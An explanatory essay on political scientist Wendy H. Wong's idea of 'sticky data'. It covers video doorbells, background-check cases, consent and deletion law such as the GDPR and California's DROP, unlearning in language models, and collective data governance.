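# Wendy H. Wong's concept of sticky data

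## What does Wong mean by calling data "sticky"?

"Sticky data" is the political scientist Wendy H. Wong's term for digital records about people, which Wong considers hard to avoid creating and even harder to escape. In *We, the Data*, Wong (2023) uses the term to explain why human rights, which took their modern form in an analogue world, fit digital records so badly.

The Schwartz Reisman Institute, a Toronto research institute that supported the book's early drafting, interviewed Wong in *We, the Data* (2023). She traces the book to a conversation with a former advisor about what artificial intelligence was doing to human life. Around the same time, after returning from maternity leave, she had begun to worry about human rights and the personal information that people share online. She read up on AI and found that technologists often left out the social and political side completely, and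 "it scared me", she says.

The book's basic term is datafication, the recording, analysis and archiving of everyday activity as digital data. Wong dates the rapid growth of such data to the mid-2000s and distinguishes datafication from railways and electrification, which changed economies by changing what was possible, because datafication reaches each person by recording nearly everything they do. The data source is the person whose activity is recorded, and the data collector is the company, government or other body that chooses to record it and holds the data. The law usually calls the source a "data subject". Wong dislikes this term because subjects, as political scientists use the word, live under rules that others make, and because it reduces a person to the topic of a file. Wong prefers "data stakeholder", meaning someone entitled to a say.

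Wong judges datafication by four values behind the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. René Cassin, who helped write the declaration, pictured human rights as a portico resting on these values. Autonomy, which the declaration calls "liberty", is acting and choosing freely. Dignity is a person's worth, as felt by that person and as shown in how others treat them. Equality means that people are treated without discrimination and at least to a certain baseline. Community, originally "brotherhood", means belonging. Wong works from these values because how data affects any particular right may change as AI advances.

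### Gum on a shoe

The term compares data to chewing gum on the sole of a shoe. It describes both individual records and datafication as a whole. Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that people will not get out of a datafied world and may not even want to, given what data and AI could do for them. She would settle for making data "a little less sticky".

The opening chapter of *We, the Data* uses "sticky" mainly to mean that data last longer than most people imagine, often in altered form. Wong gives a fuller definition in her summary of the book for the Next Big Idea Club, a site where writers present their books. There she defines sticky data as data about people that are mundane, effectively permanent, linked and co-created.

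Mundanity concerns what collectors record. People walk, take the bus and type queries into search engines every day, and they mostly cannot stop, so they cannot deprive collectors of data by living differently. Wong includes details that most people would not call information. Poon's review of the book, *On data's 'practical immortality'*, quotes a passage that lists how someone shakes a mouse while thinking, uses a credit card and commutes. Wong is not interested in debating whether a mouse movement is "personal" enough to count as personal data, because she thinks the ordinary sense of that phrase is out of date. It is hard to dispute that these activities are dull and unavoidable, but the claim that people cannot avoid having them recorded is less secure. That depends on what collectors build and what the law lets them build, and Wong herself says that datafication is not inevitable.

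By "effectively forever", Wong means that people can't fully know or control what happens to data about them. Digital files can be destroyed, since hard drives fail and companies delete things. But a deleted tweet can come back as a screenshot, and an email deleted years ago can resurface at a bad moment. In a passage that Poon quotes, Wong concedes that data "may not actually be forever", but says people may as well think of them that way, because data are out of people's control from the moment of creation.

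The book's account of Rafaela Aldaco shows how this works. Aldaco was convicted of battery at eighteen, and the courts expunged the conviction in exchange for community service and six months of probation. Years later, a housing programme accepted Aldaco, by then a single mother of two, but turned her away when she came for the key because a screening report from a company called RentGrow still listed the conviction. She lost the apartment and later lost her lawsuit. The courts had cleared their own record, but copies remained in other databases, and Aldaco had no way of knowing which ones.

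Linkedness is the easiest of the four to test. Collectors sort, pool, break up and recombine data to make predictions, and they also sell data, so a record made for one purpose ends up next to records made for others. As evidence, Wong writes that researchers in a 2016 study identified a person, along with age, gender and ethnicity, from location data in as few as two apps. The description fits *Linking Users Across Domains with Location Data* by Riederer, Kim and colleagues (2016), who worked at Columbia University and Google.

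Riederer and colleagues asked whether someone holding two sets of records without names could tell which accounts belonged to the same person, using only times and places. They divided space and time into bins and listed, for each account, the bins in which its owner had posted or paid for something. They assumed that a person's visits to a bin follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for rare events, with an average rate λ, and that each visit is recorded in the first dataset with probability p₁ and in the second with probability p₂. Under this model, two accounts of one person tend to be active in the same bins (the covariance in each bin is p₁ × p₂ × λ), while the accounts of two strangers are independent. The algorithm scores every possible pair of accounts, adding to the score when both are active in the same bin and subtracting from it when their records are incompatible, since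 nobody can be in two places at once. It then picks the set of pairs with the highest total score. They proved that, if the model holds, only the correct pairing reaches the maximum expected score.

They tried this on three pairs of datasets:

| Datasets | People and records | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram and Twitter | 1,717 people; 337,934 and 447,366 geotagged posts | Almost every declared match was correct |
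| Foursquare and Twitter | A public dataset with sparser records | Better than three earlier methods, but with many more errors |
| Phone logs and credit-card purchases | 452 people in a G20 country over four months of 2013 | Better than the earlier methods, none of which combined good precision with good recall |

The phone and card test was the hardest. More than 70,000 people appeared in both sets, but about 80 per cent of them had made fewer than ten purchases, so the researchers kept only those with at least fifty. Even among the 452 who remained, just 294 had a single location in common across the two sets.

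Wong's sentence goes somewhat further than this experiment. Riederer and colleagues linked accounts to each other but did not put names to them, and inferring age or ethnicity from someone's movements is a separate task. Her wording is closer to Columbia University's *Columbia and Google Researchers Identify New Privacy Concerns for Mobility Metadata*, a news article about the study, which says that two apps are enough to link a person's accounts "and identify him or her". The difference may be small in practice, because if one of two linked accounts carries a real name, that name now applies to the other too. Which people are studied matters more, because the method worked best on those who had left a lot of data and, in 2016, was of little use against someone who used a card once a fortnight. The study still supports the general point that two datasets can be linked even after names are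 removed from both.

A false link can stick to a person as well as a true one. When Samantha Johnson was looking for an apartment in Oregon in 2018, automated background checks confused her with five other women, one of them in jail at the time, and reported a burglary in Minnesota and meth dealing in Kentucky. Johnson managed to persuade a landlord that the record was not hers. Aldaco had no such chance, and Wong takes the two cases as a sign that stickiness affects people unequally and that race, class and occupation often make it worse.

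Wong calls co-creation "maybe the stickiest of all". Data about a person exist only when somebody does something and somebody else wants a record of it. A University of Toronto (2022) article on the research project behind the book gives the example of a face. The face belongs to its owner, but when the owner unlocks a phone with it, a third party turns it into a stream of data. Wong said then of such data that "you don't actually create that data yourself". The book shifts the emphasis and describes people as "at least co-creators", which gives them a partial claim. Because neither side has a full claim, data can cause clear harm without having a clear owner, and much of Wong's case against data ownership starts from this problem. The other three properties make data hard to escape, while co-creation weakens the position of a person who wants a record gone, without making the record last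 longer.

Wong accepts that digital data are easy to copy and move, but says they are sticky for four "other reasons". *Why data about people are so hard to govern*, by Wong, Duncan and Lake, instead begins with easy transfer and replication, then adds co-creation and the near-zero value of any single data point, which leaves individuals with little to bargain with. Some of the four properties don't depend on copying or moving data. A video that never left its first server would still show an ordinary walk to the shops, and the walker would still have no say over how long it stayed there. Linkedness is harder to separate from copying, since data can hardly get from one dataset to another unless someone copies or moves them. In the Schwartz Reisman interview, Wong brings up copying and transfer when explaining how data are linked.

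### The video doorbell

The running example in the book's first chapter is the video doorbell, particularly Ring, the market leader, which Amazon bought in 2018. Wong invents a family, the Madeups, who live on a city street near bars and shops. The teenage twins talk their mother, Claire, into buying a Ring, and she comes to like seeing from work that they are home. When neighbours complain of stolen parcels, the family widens the camera's range to capture more foot traffic and starts sharing footage on Neighbors, Ring's neighbourhood-watch app. Claire later counts fifty video doorbells on the ten-minute walk to the grocery store.

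Those cameras record mundane things, such as people fetching groceries and children coming home from school. An owner with a subscription can download the footage and keep it indefinitely, and the people in it will never know. One camera catches only a few seconds of a walk, but if somebody combined the clips from fifty cameras along the same streets, they would have a fair record of who goes where and when. Each clip is co-created by a pedestrian who walks past, a householder who puts up the camera, and Ring, which runs the system behind it. This is more complicated than one source and one collector, because the householder decides to record and Ring stores the result, while the person on film may have no dealings with either.

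Claire's husband, Jason, thinks the family is doing nothing wrong and that the children's safety matters more. Jack, one of the twins, makes the better objection that switching off one camera changes very little unless the neighbours switch theirs off too. Claire complains that most of the people on film did not choose the cameras, and that some of them have to walk that way to catch a bus.

Police access means more people may see the footage. The book reports that Ring had partnered with at least 1,800 American law enforcement agencies. Some of those deals had involved free doorbells, maps of Ring users and a portal through which officers could ask owners for video without a warrant. In 2021 Ring made such requests public on Neighbors, though police could still take a warrant to the company.

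Ring changed the arrangement again in September 2025, when it launched Community Requests, which it runs with Axon, a maker of tasers and body cameras (Ring, 2025). A local police force posts a public appeal with the incident, the time and a map, and camera owners in the area can answer or ignore it. According to Ring's *Getting started with Community Requests*, the force does not learn who ignored it. If an owner sends a clip, it goes to Axon's evidence system, and the investigator gets the owner's home address and email. The owner cannot then take the clip back or have it deleted. A planned connection to Flock Safety, known for its licence-plate readers, never launched. Ring (2026) attributed the February cancellation to time and resources, while *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* (Gil, 2026) links it to a backlash over a Super Bowl advertisement for Ring's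 lost-pet search. Jason could still find support in Ring's announcement. After a shooting near Brown University in December 2025, seven neighbours shared 168 videos, and by Ring's account one of them led police to a key witness.

Encryption may matter more than any of this. In August 2026 Amazon announced Throw Away the Key Encryption, or TAKE, which began a phased rollout in September and is to become the default for Ring customers worldwide. Ring keeps a copy of a video's keys for 24 hours to run features such as alerts and search, then deletes it, leaving the keys on the customer's devices. For customers with TAKE, Gil reports, Ring can answer a warrant only with account details and video files that are still encrypted. The app can temporarily share a key with Ring again when a customer opens an old recording that needs processing. In *Cold TAKE*, written for the digital rights group the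 Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) concede that TAKE might add a "speed bump" but say it falls well short of the privacy people should demand. TAKE reduces Ring's long-term access to the footage, so "effectively forever" is less true of the company than it was in 2023. But the keys go to the camera's owner, not to people who walk past it, who still have no way to find out whether a clip exists.

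### People who stick to their data

Wong also argues that if data stick to people, then "humans ought also be sticky to data," so nobody should treat data about people as mere objects to sort, pool and process, as though the data were no longer connected to those people.

This is a moral claim, and the four properties do not prove it. They describe data, and a reader could accept all four and still conclude that people should adapt to them. Wong herself mentions adjusting expectations as one possible response, alongside regulation. Her argument also needs the premise that data come from people who hold rights, so that anyone who works with the data is still dealing with those people. She does not want all sharing to stop, because social, economic and political life depends on being able to know things about people. Collectors may therefore continue some sorting and pooling, but how much they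 can do before they treat people's data as mere objects depends on a balance between sources and collectors. Wong does not say in the opening chapter where that balance lies.

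## Why would stickiness defeat consent, ownership and deletion?

If data about people are this sticky, a person acting alone can do little about them. Yet most privacy rules rely on each person to agree or refuse, claim the data as property, or ask for their deletion. Wong argues that privacy, property and the "right to be forgotten" are all problematic ways of defining data rights because data are co-created. Wong discusses consent less in the opening chapter, but writes that opting out does not seem "tenable or even plausible" when collection is so pervasive, and that giving up a device is a considerable loss for its user but hardly affects the collector. This section reconstructs the rest of the argument from such remarks and the other three properties of sticky data.

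Consent justifies a practice only if people could have refused. Mundanity makes refusal too difficult, because collectors record things that people have to do every day. Linkedness means that even someone free to refuse cannot know what they are agreeing to. The people whose Instagram and Twitter accounts Riederer and colleagues matched had little reason to expect that anyone would line up their posts by time and place. Other people's consent matters too. Someone who uploads an address book hands over the numbers of friends who agreed to nothing, and Wong says that each household's private decision about a video doorbell has collective effects.

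The permanence of data makes consent hard to take back. A person can withdraw consent from the company that obtained it, but this doesn't affect anyone who has since received a copy. The remaining option is to claim the data as property, but co-creation makes that difficult. *Kolonisasi Kewargaan Digital* (Al Akbar, 2026), an Indonesian review of Wong's book, summarises her chapter on data rights as saying that attempts to protect people keep falling back on the language of ownership, as if co-created data were an object that one party could hold. On Al Akbar's reading, privacy and the right to be forgotten fail for a similar reason, because they miss the relational and collective character of data.

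Individuals have a weak bargaining position, and Wong and colleagues add that data collection is winner-take-all, since those with the most data can get more accuracy and use out of them. This leads to natural oligopolies. They also argue that the value of data lies in combining them with proprietary algorithms. They examine a public effort at governance (the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, or GDPR), a private one (the "privacy nutrition labels" in Apple's App Store) and a collective one (the First Nations Information Governance Centre in Canada). They conclude that private solutions are ineffective and that public ones will probably fall short too, because the platforms' market power over individuals will reappear in politics.

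The bargaining argument is strongest against schemes in which people sell or license their data individually. It is weaker against a right that a legislature grants, since nobody has to bargain for that. The near-zero value of a single data point may help here, because a company that loses almost nothing by deleting one person's record has little reason to fight over it. A record worth little to the collector can also have serious consequences for the person it describes, as when Rafaela Aldaco lost a home because of one entry in a database.

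### What kept Aldaco's record alive

In Wong's account, the courts expunged Aldaco's conviction but private databases kept it. Easterbrook (2019), the federal appeals court's opinion in *Aldaco v. RentGrow*, gives a different history. Aldaco pleaded guilty to battery in 1996 and received six months' supervision, an arrangement in which an Illinois court enters a finding of guilt, waits, and dismisses the charge if the defendant complies. She complied, and the court dismissed the charge. Easterbrook writes that she could then have had the record expunged but never asked. On this account, the courts had not erased the record that RentGrow reported nineteen years later.

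The dispute was about whether RentGrow could report it. The Fair Credit Reporting Act, a federal law that covers background checks, bars reporting agencies from disclosing arrests and other adverse items more than seven years old, but lets them report convictions of any age. Aldaco argued that supervision does not count as a conviction in Illinois. The court held that federal law defines "conviction" and that a guilty plea is enough. RentGrow had wrongly reported the supervision as sixty months instead of six. But the landlord turned away anyone with a record of battery or assault, whatever the sentence, so the court found that the mistake had not caused the refusal.

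Databases help explain how a screening company could find a case from 1996, but the company could lawfully report it because Congress did not give convictions the same seven-year limit as arrests. Under that limit, RentGrow could not lawfully have reported the record, even if it had been in the same databases. Expunged records may well survive in private hands, as Wong says, but Aldaco's case is poor evidence of that.

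Aldaco's case is better evidence of how little individual rights achieve when people have to know exactly how to use them. She had consented to the background check as part of applying for the apartment. She also used her right to dispute the report, but she incorrectly told the company that the record was not hers, and she did not mention the wrong sentence length or the dismissal. The company was required to check only what she disputed.

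Samantha Johnson had the opposite problem, because the records were real but belonged to other women. Wong attributes this to algorithms that ignored how common her name was. A right to dispute suits her case much better. Under the Act, an agency must follow reasonable procedures to ensure accuracy. When a consumer challenges an item, the agency must reinvestigate free of charge and correct or delete the item if it is wrong, normally within 30 days. A formal correction would have been more reliable than finding a landlord who would listen, but it would have applied only at the agency that made it, and another agency could still make the same false match.

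### Rights that do not need an owner

European data protection law largely avoids the ownership problem. The GDPR covers information relating to an identifiable person, whoever made it, and gives that person rights to access, correct and erase it without treating them as its owner. Consent is one of six legal bases for processing personal data. The others are a contract with the person, a legal obligation, someone's vital interests, a public task, and the legitimate interests of the collector or a third party, provided that the person's own interests do not override them. Showing that consent fails therefore does not by itself show that the GDPR fails. A collector with another legal basis does not have to ask for consent, so Europeans have less power to refuse than cookie banners suggest.

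A person can demand erasure only under certain conditions, such as when the collector no longer needs the data for the original purpose, or when the person withdraws consent and the collector has no other legal basis for processing them. Even then, the collector can refuse if it needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim, or if freedom of expression requires it to keep them. One provision deals with something very like stickiness. A collector that has made data public and now has to erase them must take reasonable steps to tell others who are processing the data that the person wants links and copies erased too. This does not guarantee that the copies will be erased.

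Co-creation does not rule out rights for one party. A doctor and a patient create a medical record together, and the patient can have a right to see and correct it without owning it. The partial claim that Wong allows sources could be strong enough to stop some uses of the data, and being a "data stakeholder" seems to require roughly this kind of claim. Co-creation is a good argument against exclusive ownership by companies or individuals, but a much weaker one against deletion, because a person can have a right to have a record deleted without owning it.

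Urban, in *Governing Data*, defends the individual more ambitiously, treating privacy as a fundamental right that belongs at the centre of data governance. Urban argues that California has built autonomy into its updated version of "notice and choice", the model in which companies disclose what they do and consumers decide. This answers the charge that individual rights are irrelevant, but consumers must still decide without knowing what a linked dataset will later reveal.

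### Consent that costs the collector

Consent might also protect people who use it badly. In *Consent as Friction*, a draft law review article, Guggenberger agrees with much of the case against consent. For years, people had to accept boilerplate terms that authorised sweeping data collection or stay off the platforms, a practice Guggenberger calls "surveillance by adhesion". In July 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority, the European Court of Justice held that Meta's terms of service were not an adequate legal basis for using personal data to target advertisements. Platforms now have to obtain real consent or give up personalised advertising.

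Real consent is hard to get. As Guggenberger reads the ruling, a platform must offer an equivalent service that uses less data and charge little or nothing for it, and people must use that service in practice. An advertising-free version at five dollars a month would presumably not qualify. People can withdraw consent at any time, and the platform must ask again before using their data for a new purpose. These demands may make personalised advertising unprofitable and push platforms towards contextual advertising, which matches an advertisement to the content around it rather than to the person.

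The argument here is that consent requirements hinder data collection. It does not depend on users making well-informed choices, since Guggenberger calls user control over data a failed notion. Unlike deletion, consent requirements take effect before data is collected, so there is less to link or erase later, and even people who would have clicked "yes" benefit. The claim about European advertising is still a prediction. The evidence from biometrics is firmer, since Guggenberger reports that strict state consent laws led several leading technology companies not to launch intrusive facial recognition applications. This also spares bystanders from being scanned by those applications, which no bystander could achieve by refusing consent.

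Riley (2025), in *Governing AI starts with giving users control over their data*, defends user control on different grounds. Riley works for the Data Transfer Initiative, which promotes portability, the ability to move one's data between services. Its principles would let people download their personal data from AI services in a machine-readable form, or have one service send it directly to another. People can usually download their conversation histories today, but Riley cites fears that companies will later use control of this data to keep customers from leaving.

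Portability does not require data to have a sole owner, and it makes use of how easily data can be copied. But copying a history to a new service does not in itself remove it from the old one, so portability does little about stickiness. The principles also exclude training data and model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Portability gives people a way to leave a service, which matters for competition, but someone whose data went into a model without their knowledge has nothing to transfer.

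### Deletion in California

California's Delete Act of 2023 is now a large practical test of the claim that data last "effectively forever". It applies to data brokers, businesses that gather and sell personal information that people did not give them directly. According to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2026), residents have been able since 1 January 2026 to send a single request to every registered broker through the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform, or DROP, and brokers have had to process the requests since 1 August. Previously people had to contact each broker separately, and few seem to have done so, judging by Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests*, published before the August deadline. Tom Kemp, the executive director of the state's privacy agency, sounded rather like Wong when he said that individual control puts "all these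 'chores' on consumers", according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), a resident enters details such as an email address and a phone number, and the platform hashes them, turning them into scrambled codes. Brokers download the codes, hash their own records in the same way and look for matches. A broker that finds one must delete all non-exempt data it holds about the person and repeat the process every 45 days in case it has collected the data again.

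The repetition matters because data often persist through fresh collection, which a one-off request cannot stop. To keep deleting someone's data, a broker must be able to identify them. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a blog series from the privacy company Sirveil, notes that brokers must keep the minimum personal information they need to go on honouring the request.

More than 550,000 people had signed up for DROP by the start of October, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026). At least one broker had deleted data about 99 per cent of them, and at least 100 brokers had done so for 70 per cent. By 24 November the agency was reporting over 600,000 users and an average of more than 200 deletions for each, according to Tobin. Safar writes in *California DROP Is Now Enforceable. Are Data Brokers Ready?* that only about 30 per cent of brokers had begun processing requests when the agency's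 board met in August. Brokers that ignore requests risk a fine, which the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit puts at $200 per request per day, or $6,000 for one request ignored for thirty days.

But these totals come from the brokers' own reports. As Tobin points out, a count of deletions does not show whether a broker held one phone number or a full profile, and the independent audits that the Act requires do not begin until 2028. CalPrivacy's *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026) warns that brokers have already put incorrect information in their registrations, which is some reason for caution about their other reports. In June, The Markup's *Californians can protect their personal data with one click* (2026) asked residents to help test whether brokers comply.

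DROP also leaves a lot of data alone:

- Brokers can keep information that a person gave them directly and information from public records, so a court record like Aldaco's would probably stay.
- They can leave backup copies in place until they restore them or use them commercially.
- If the details in a request match several people, a broker may keep the data and only has to stop selling or sharing them.
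- "Record not found" may mean that a broker has nothing, or that it knows the person by another email address.

Companies that never registered as data brokers receive no deletion requests. A broker's past customers don't receive them either, unless they are registered brokers themselves. CalPrivacy notes that brokered data can end up with developers of generative AI. California's general privacy law also currently lets a business refuse to delete personal information it obtained from a third party. From January 2027, the right to delete will cover that information too, according to CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

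"Effectively forever" is therefore too strong for data that a registered broker holds about someone who has asked for deletion, at least if the brokers' reports are accurate. It still fairly describes public records and copies that brokers have already sold to companies outside the registry. The weaker idea behind the phrase, that people cannot fully know what happens to data about them, is better supported, because a DROP user can look up what each broker reports but cannot check whether the report is accurate.

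Scale is another difficulty. In a state of about 39 million people, 600,000 users is a good start for a new service but a small share of the people whose data is sold by brokers. *The One-Stop-Shop Is One Step in the Right Direction*, a law review essay about a proposed national platform for victims of online abuse, makes the broader objection that such a system still deals with data "one consumer at a time" and doesn't change companies' incentives to collect it. The essay is more favourable to limits on what companies can use data for, and to data minimisation, the rule that a collector should gather only what a stated purpose needs.

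### What is left of individual control

Linkedness is the main reason stickiness would defeat consent, ownership and deletion. Legislators and courts can make refusal easier, limit how long records are kept and give people rights in data that they only partly created. But they cannot help anyone foresee which other datasets a record will be linked to, and however carefully one person chooses, friends and strangers will still supply data that reveal something about that person. Wong puts more weight on co-creation, although that mainly defeats ownership.

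Open-ended consent also fails when data are linked. Consent to a narrow purpose can still work if the collector has to offer a real alternative and ask again before doing anything new. The right to dispute a false report can still work too, as can a standing deletion order against companies that the state can identify. Portability still works as a way to change services. But none of these protections relies on the individual alone. DROP takes a resident less than ten minutes because the state makes brokers register, runs the platform and can fine brokers who ignore it.

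## What does stickiness imply for governing AI?

If a state can make data brokers register and delete data, it might also control what AI companies do with data about people. Wong divides AI into computing power, algorithms and data, and argues for starting with data. In a May 2024 article for The Conversation, she argued that the first two change too fast for governance to keep up, whereas governments have long experience with data. They run censuses, decide which categories forms include, and let researchers see individual census answers only through restricted data centres. AI companies currently need a great deal of data, so whoever controls the data has some control over what the companies can build. As Wong told the Schwartz Reisman Institute in 2023, "if we regulate data, we're effectively regulating algorithms".

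In that interview she went further and said that society would not need accountability "in the same way" from algorithmic black boxes. The 2024 article more cautiously accepts that algorithms need regulation too, and calls existing efforts to regulate uses of AI incomplete rather than wrong. This position is easier to defend, partly because governments mostly have experience with data they collected themselves. A census office knows what it asked and who answered, while a regulator examining an AI company must first find out what data the company scraped or bought.

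### Faces and the dead

Facial recognition, one of the book's two main AI examples, suits the argument well. Software turns a photograph of a face into a list of numbers and compares it with lists made from other photographs. A close match can supply a name and any other information filed under it. People cannot separate themselves from their faces, and a face can link a doorbell clip to a passport photo even if the two collectors have never dealt with each other. Without stored photographs, the software cannot name anyone, so limits on those collections would restrict the algorithm much as Wong says.

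They would do less about bias. Wong notes that facial recognition has worked against certain races and genders. The University of Toronto's *Experts discuss AI, data and human rights at U of T event* (2025) reports that, at a panel, she cited research by the lawyer and anthropologist Petra Molnar on its use on refugees. If a system often misidentifies dark-skinned women, one common remedy is to train it on more photographs of them, which means collecting more data about them.

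The other example is the chatbot that imitates a dead person. The journalist James Vlahos built Dadbot after his father, John, learned in April 2016 that he had lung cancer. The MIT Press Reader's *Chatting With the Dead* describes twelve recorded 90-minute sessions, which produced 91,970 words. Vlahos wanted the bot to have his father's humour as well as his life story. Poon quotes a sarcastic reply to self-promotion, "Well, hot dribbling spit", that the bot was meant to reproduce. The bot also had to stop joking if the user was sad. Vlahos later launched HereAfter AI to offer other families something similar.

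Dadbot is the easy case because John Vlahos gave permission. Poon mentions the hologram of Robert Kardashian that in 2020, years after his death, told his daughter Kim that she had married the "most genius man in the whole world". In an interview for The Creative Process' *Does privacy exist anymore?*, Wong says that some systems can bring people back in ways they may not have agreed to. She says that people talk differently to the police than to their friends, and that a bot built from everything they left behind takes that discretion away. The dead cannot object, and Wong writes that people have no way to opt out while alive. A rule about data could at least settle who may use a dead person's messages, and for what.

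### A registry for sensitive data

Wong's most detailed proposal in The Conversation is a domestic or even global registry for companies that want to collect potentially sensitive data about people. A company would have to explain why it needs the data and add safeguards if it makes the data widely accessible. The registry could reject the request or approve it for a limited time or purpose. Regulators could then look for unauthorised collection and punish those responsible. Wong wants the process to be onerous enough that companies decide some data are not worth the paperwork. California requires data brokers to register but not to justify what they collect.

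It is hard to decide which data count as "sensitive", because linking can make even dull records revealing. A registry limited to medical files and face scans would miss most of the data Wong calls sticky, while one that covered everything would require an application from every shop with a loyalty card. The largest companies, whose power worries Wong most, would also find the paperwork easiest because they can afford the lawyers.

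In the same article, she calls stronger, more global enforcement of existing data minimisation policies "a better idea and a more appropriate framework", and she wants governments to encourage models that learn from less data. She notes that young children learn to generalise from far fewer words than a large language model needs. Minimisation is meant for data about people, and she told The Creative Process that she might not apply it to climate science, where more data improve the models. But a model that needs less data is not necessarily less intrusive, since Vlahos needed fewer than 92,000 words to imitate his father.

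Wong argues that bans come too late. The EU's AI Act bans or restricts uses such as real-time biometric identification in public, but this "doesn't take away the fact that the data can and have been collected". A registry that controlled only new collection would have the same weakness. Wong would have it approve uses as well, so a government could make companies register the data they already hold and delete any it does not approve. That would work on a company that still has a dataset and admits to it, but it would not recover copies sold abroad. A company whose permission expires may also have already trained a model on the data.

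Canada has not tried any of this. The government's AI bill died when Justin Trudeau prorogued parliament, and the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation* reports that no binding rules have replaced it. In The Source's *Canada's AI strategy reads like old news* (2026), Wong criticises the new federal strategy for calling data about people a "strategic national asset" while saying little about how the government will look after them. By her count, about $2.1 billion of the strategy's $2.3 billion goes to AI companies, digital infrastructure and partnerships, and $50 million to safety research. Treating data as an asset is awkward for her own argument, because it gives the government a reason to want more data.

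### Data already inside a model

Training a language model adjusts billions of numerical weights a little at a time, and one person's details may affect many of them, so the model has no separate entry for that person that could be deleted. The company can remove the details from its training data and retrain the model from scratch, but this is expensive. Researchers have therefore developed "unlearning" methods, which alter a finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data.

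Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model. They applied unlearning methods to models that had learned particular news articles and books, then stored the weights at lower numerical precision, a routine way to reduce the memory a model needs. Methods designed to keep the model useful left an average of 21 per cent of the targeted knowledge at full precision and 83 per cent at four bits per weight. These methods change the weights so little that rounding can undo much of the change. The experiment used published text, so the percentages may differ for a private individual who appears in a handful of documents. The problem matters most for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot stop users from lowering the precision.

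Leaving someone's data out before training works better for that person, but it can affect other people. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) varied which personal details the training text contained and checked which ones a model memorised. Adding some details increased the memorisation of others by as much as 7.5 times. Removing some could lead the model to memorise others that it had not memorised before. One person's opt-out can therefore expose someone else's details, which is a good reason not to leave privacy to individual requests.

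The EU's GDPR lets companies train AI on personal data without consent if they have another legal basis. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that legitimate interests can be that basis. The board also said that a model trained on personal data does not automatically count as anonymous, and that regulators may order a company to erase a model it trained unlawfully. Erasing the whole model avoids the problem of partial unlearning, but a regulator is unlikely to order it for one complainant.

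The European Commission proposed looser rules in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. One would state in the GDPR itself that legitimate interests can cover AI development, with a right for people to object. In *From Clicks to Consensus*, Kyi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) call the package controversial and note that it would also change how companies obtain consent. They add that the AI Act regulates the training of AI systems less than their deployment. Wong would put more emphasis on regulating training than deployment.

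### Stakeholders and literacy

Wong wants the people described by the data to have a say alongside regulators. She sees them as co-creators of the data as well as its subjects. She considers calling them "data citizens" but settles on "stakeholders", because nobody is a citizen of a corporation and not everyone can afford to be a shareholder. Large technology companies still govern people, though they use access rules and algorithms instead of laws. In a lecture at Carleton University, she called on policymakers and citizens to "govern the governors".

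A stake is of little use unless people can act on it together. Wong observes that algorithms put people into groups they did not choose and usually do not know about, which removes the common identity that political movements depend on. For example, people whom a lender's model has marked as likely to miss a payment cannot find one another, whereas workers in one factory can see that they share an employer.

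Wong's long-term answer is a human right to data literacy, as an extension of the existing right to education. She wants people to understand why a phone collects the data it does, rather than just how to use one, and how many human decisions about data and programming go into an answer from ChatGPT. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *A new generation reflects on data and human rights* quotes Lola Bjork Zegers, a guest at the book's launch, as saying that this would take public libraries, access to computers and outreach programmes.

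Literacy might produce voters who demand something like the registry, but it does not give them access to a company's records. Even someone who understands location data well cannot find out who bought theirs. The right to literacy would do more if collectors also had a duty to disclose what they hold and how they sort people.

### Deciding as a group

First Nations in Canada already have a collective system. They developed the principles of ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP) in 1998, after research that had failed to respect their rights and interests. The First Nations Information Governance Centre (2022) has looked after the principles since 2010. According to the centre's *OCAP Video Transcript* (2023), First Nations people own their information individually and as a community. Control lets them decide who uses it, how and on what conditions. They also determine access to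 it wherever it is held, and possession gives them the practical power to enforce the other three principles.

Some First Nations have passed their own privacy laws, set up committees to review research and negotiated data-sharing agreements, according to the University of Toronto Libraries' *The First Nations Principles of Ownership, Control, Access, and Possession (OCAP®)*. A company that wanted a nation's health records to train a diagnostic model could therefore need approval from a committee with the power to refuse, rather than consent from each patient. If the nation holds the records, it can also let the company run an analysis without giving it a copy.

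OCAP keeps the language of ownership, which Wong thinks is unsuited to co-created data. But in OCAP, ownership supports a people's claim to govern itself, which holds even if others helped make the data. The claim does require a community with members, institutions and some legal authority, which the users of a photo app do not have. Possession protects records only while the nation holds them, so a nation cannot use OCAP to retrieve text that a company has already scraped from the web.

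People without such a community could join an organisation that bargains for them. Duncan (2023), in *Data protection beyond data rights*, starts from Wong's idea of co-creation and examines data trusts, cooperatives, unions and decentralised online organisations. Some would negotiate limits on how members' data is used without holding the data themselves. This addresses individuals' weak bargaining power, but a collector can still infer things about members from data about people who never joined.

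Kyi and colleagues propose a "consent assembly" that would decide on uses of data for everyone affected. It is modelled on citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people study a public question and recommend an answer. A regulator or company would submit a written request describing what it wants to do with the data, why, and what the effects might be. Organisers would invite a random sample of the population and select from the volunteers so that the panel matched the population in age, gender and other respects, possibly including attitudes to privacy. Existing citizens' assemblies usually have 30 to 200 members. The panel would question companies, lawyers and independent experts, and then accept the request, reject it or attach conditions. Only recommendations with at least 75 per cent support would go forward, and a new panel would meet if the technology or the law changed.

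One of the two worked examples concerns AI. A start-up offers to pay several platforms for images that users uploaded years earlier. The users had agreed to "sharing data with third parties", but could not have foreseen generative AI, and many of the people in the photographs never had an account. The assembly therefore includes non-users, and a separate panel of women and racialised people meets. The assembly refuses the offer. Including non-users deals with linkedness better than any consent form, because it gives some representation to people who appear in the background of someone else's photo.

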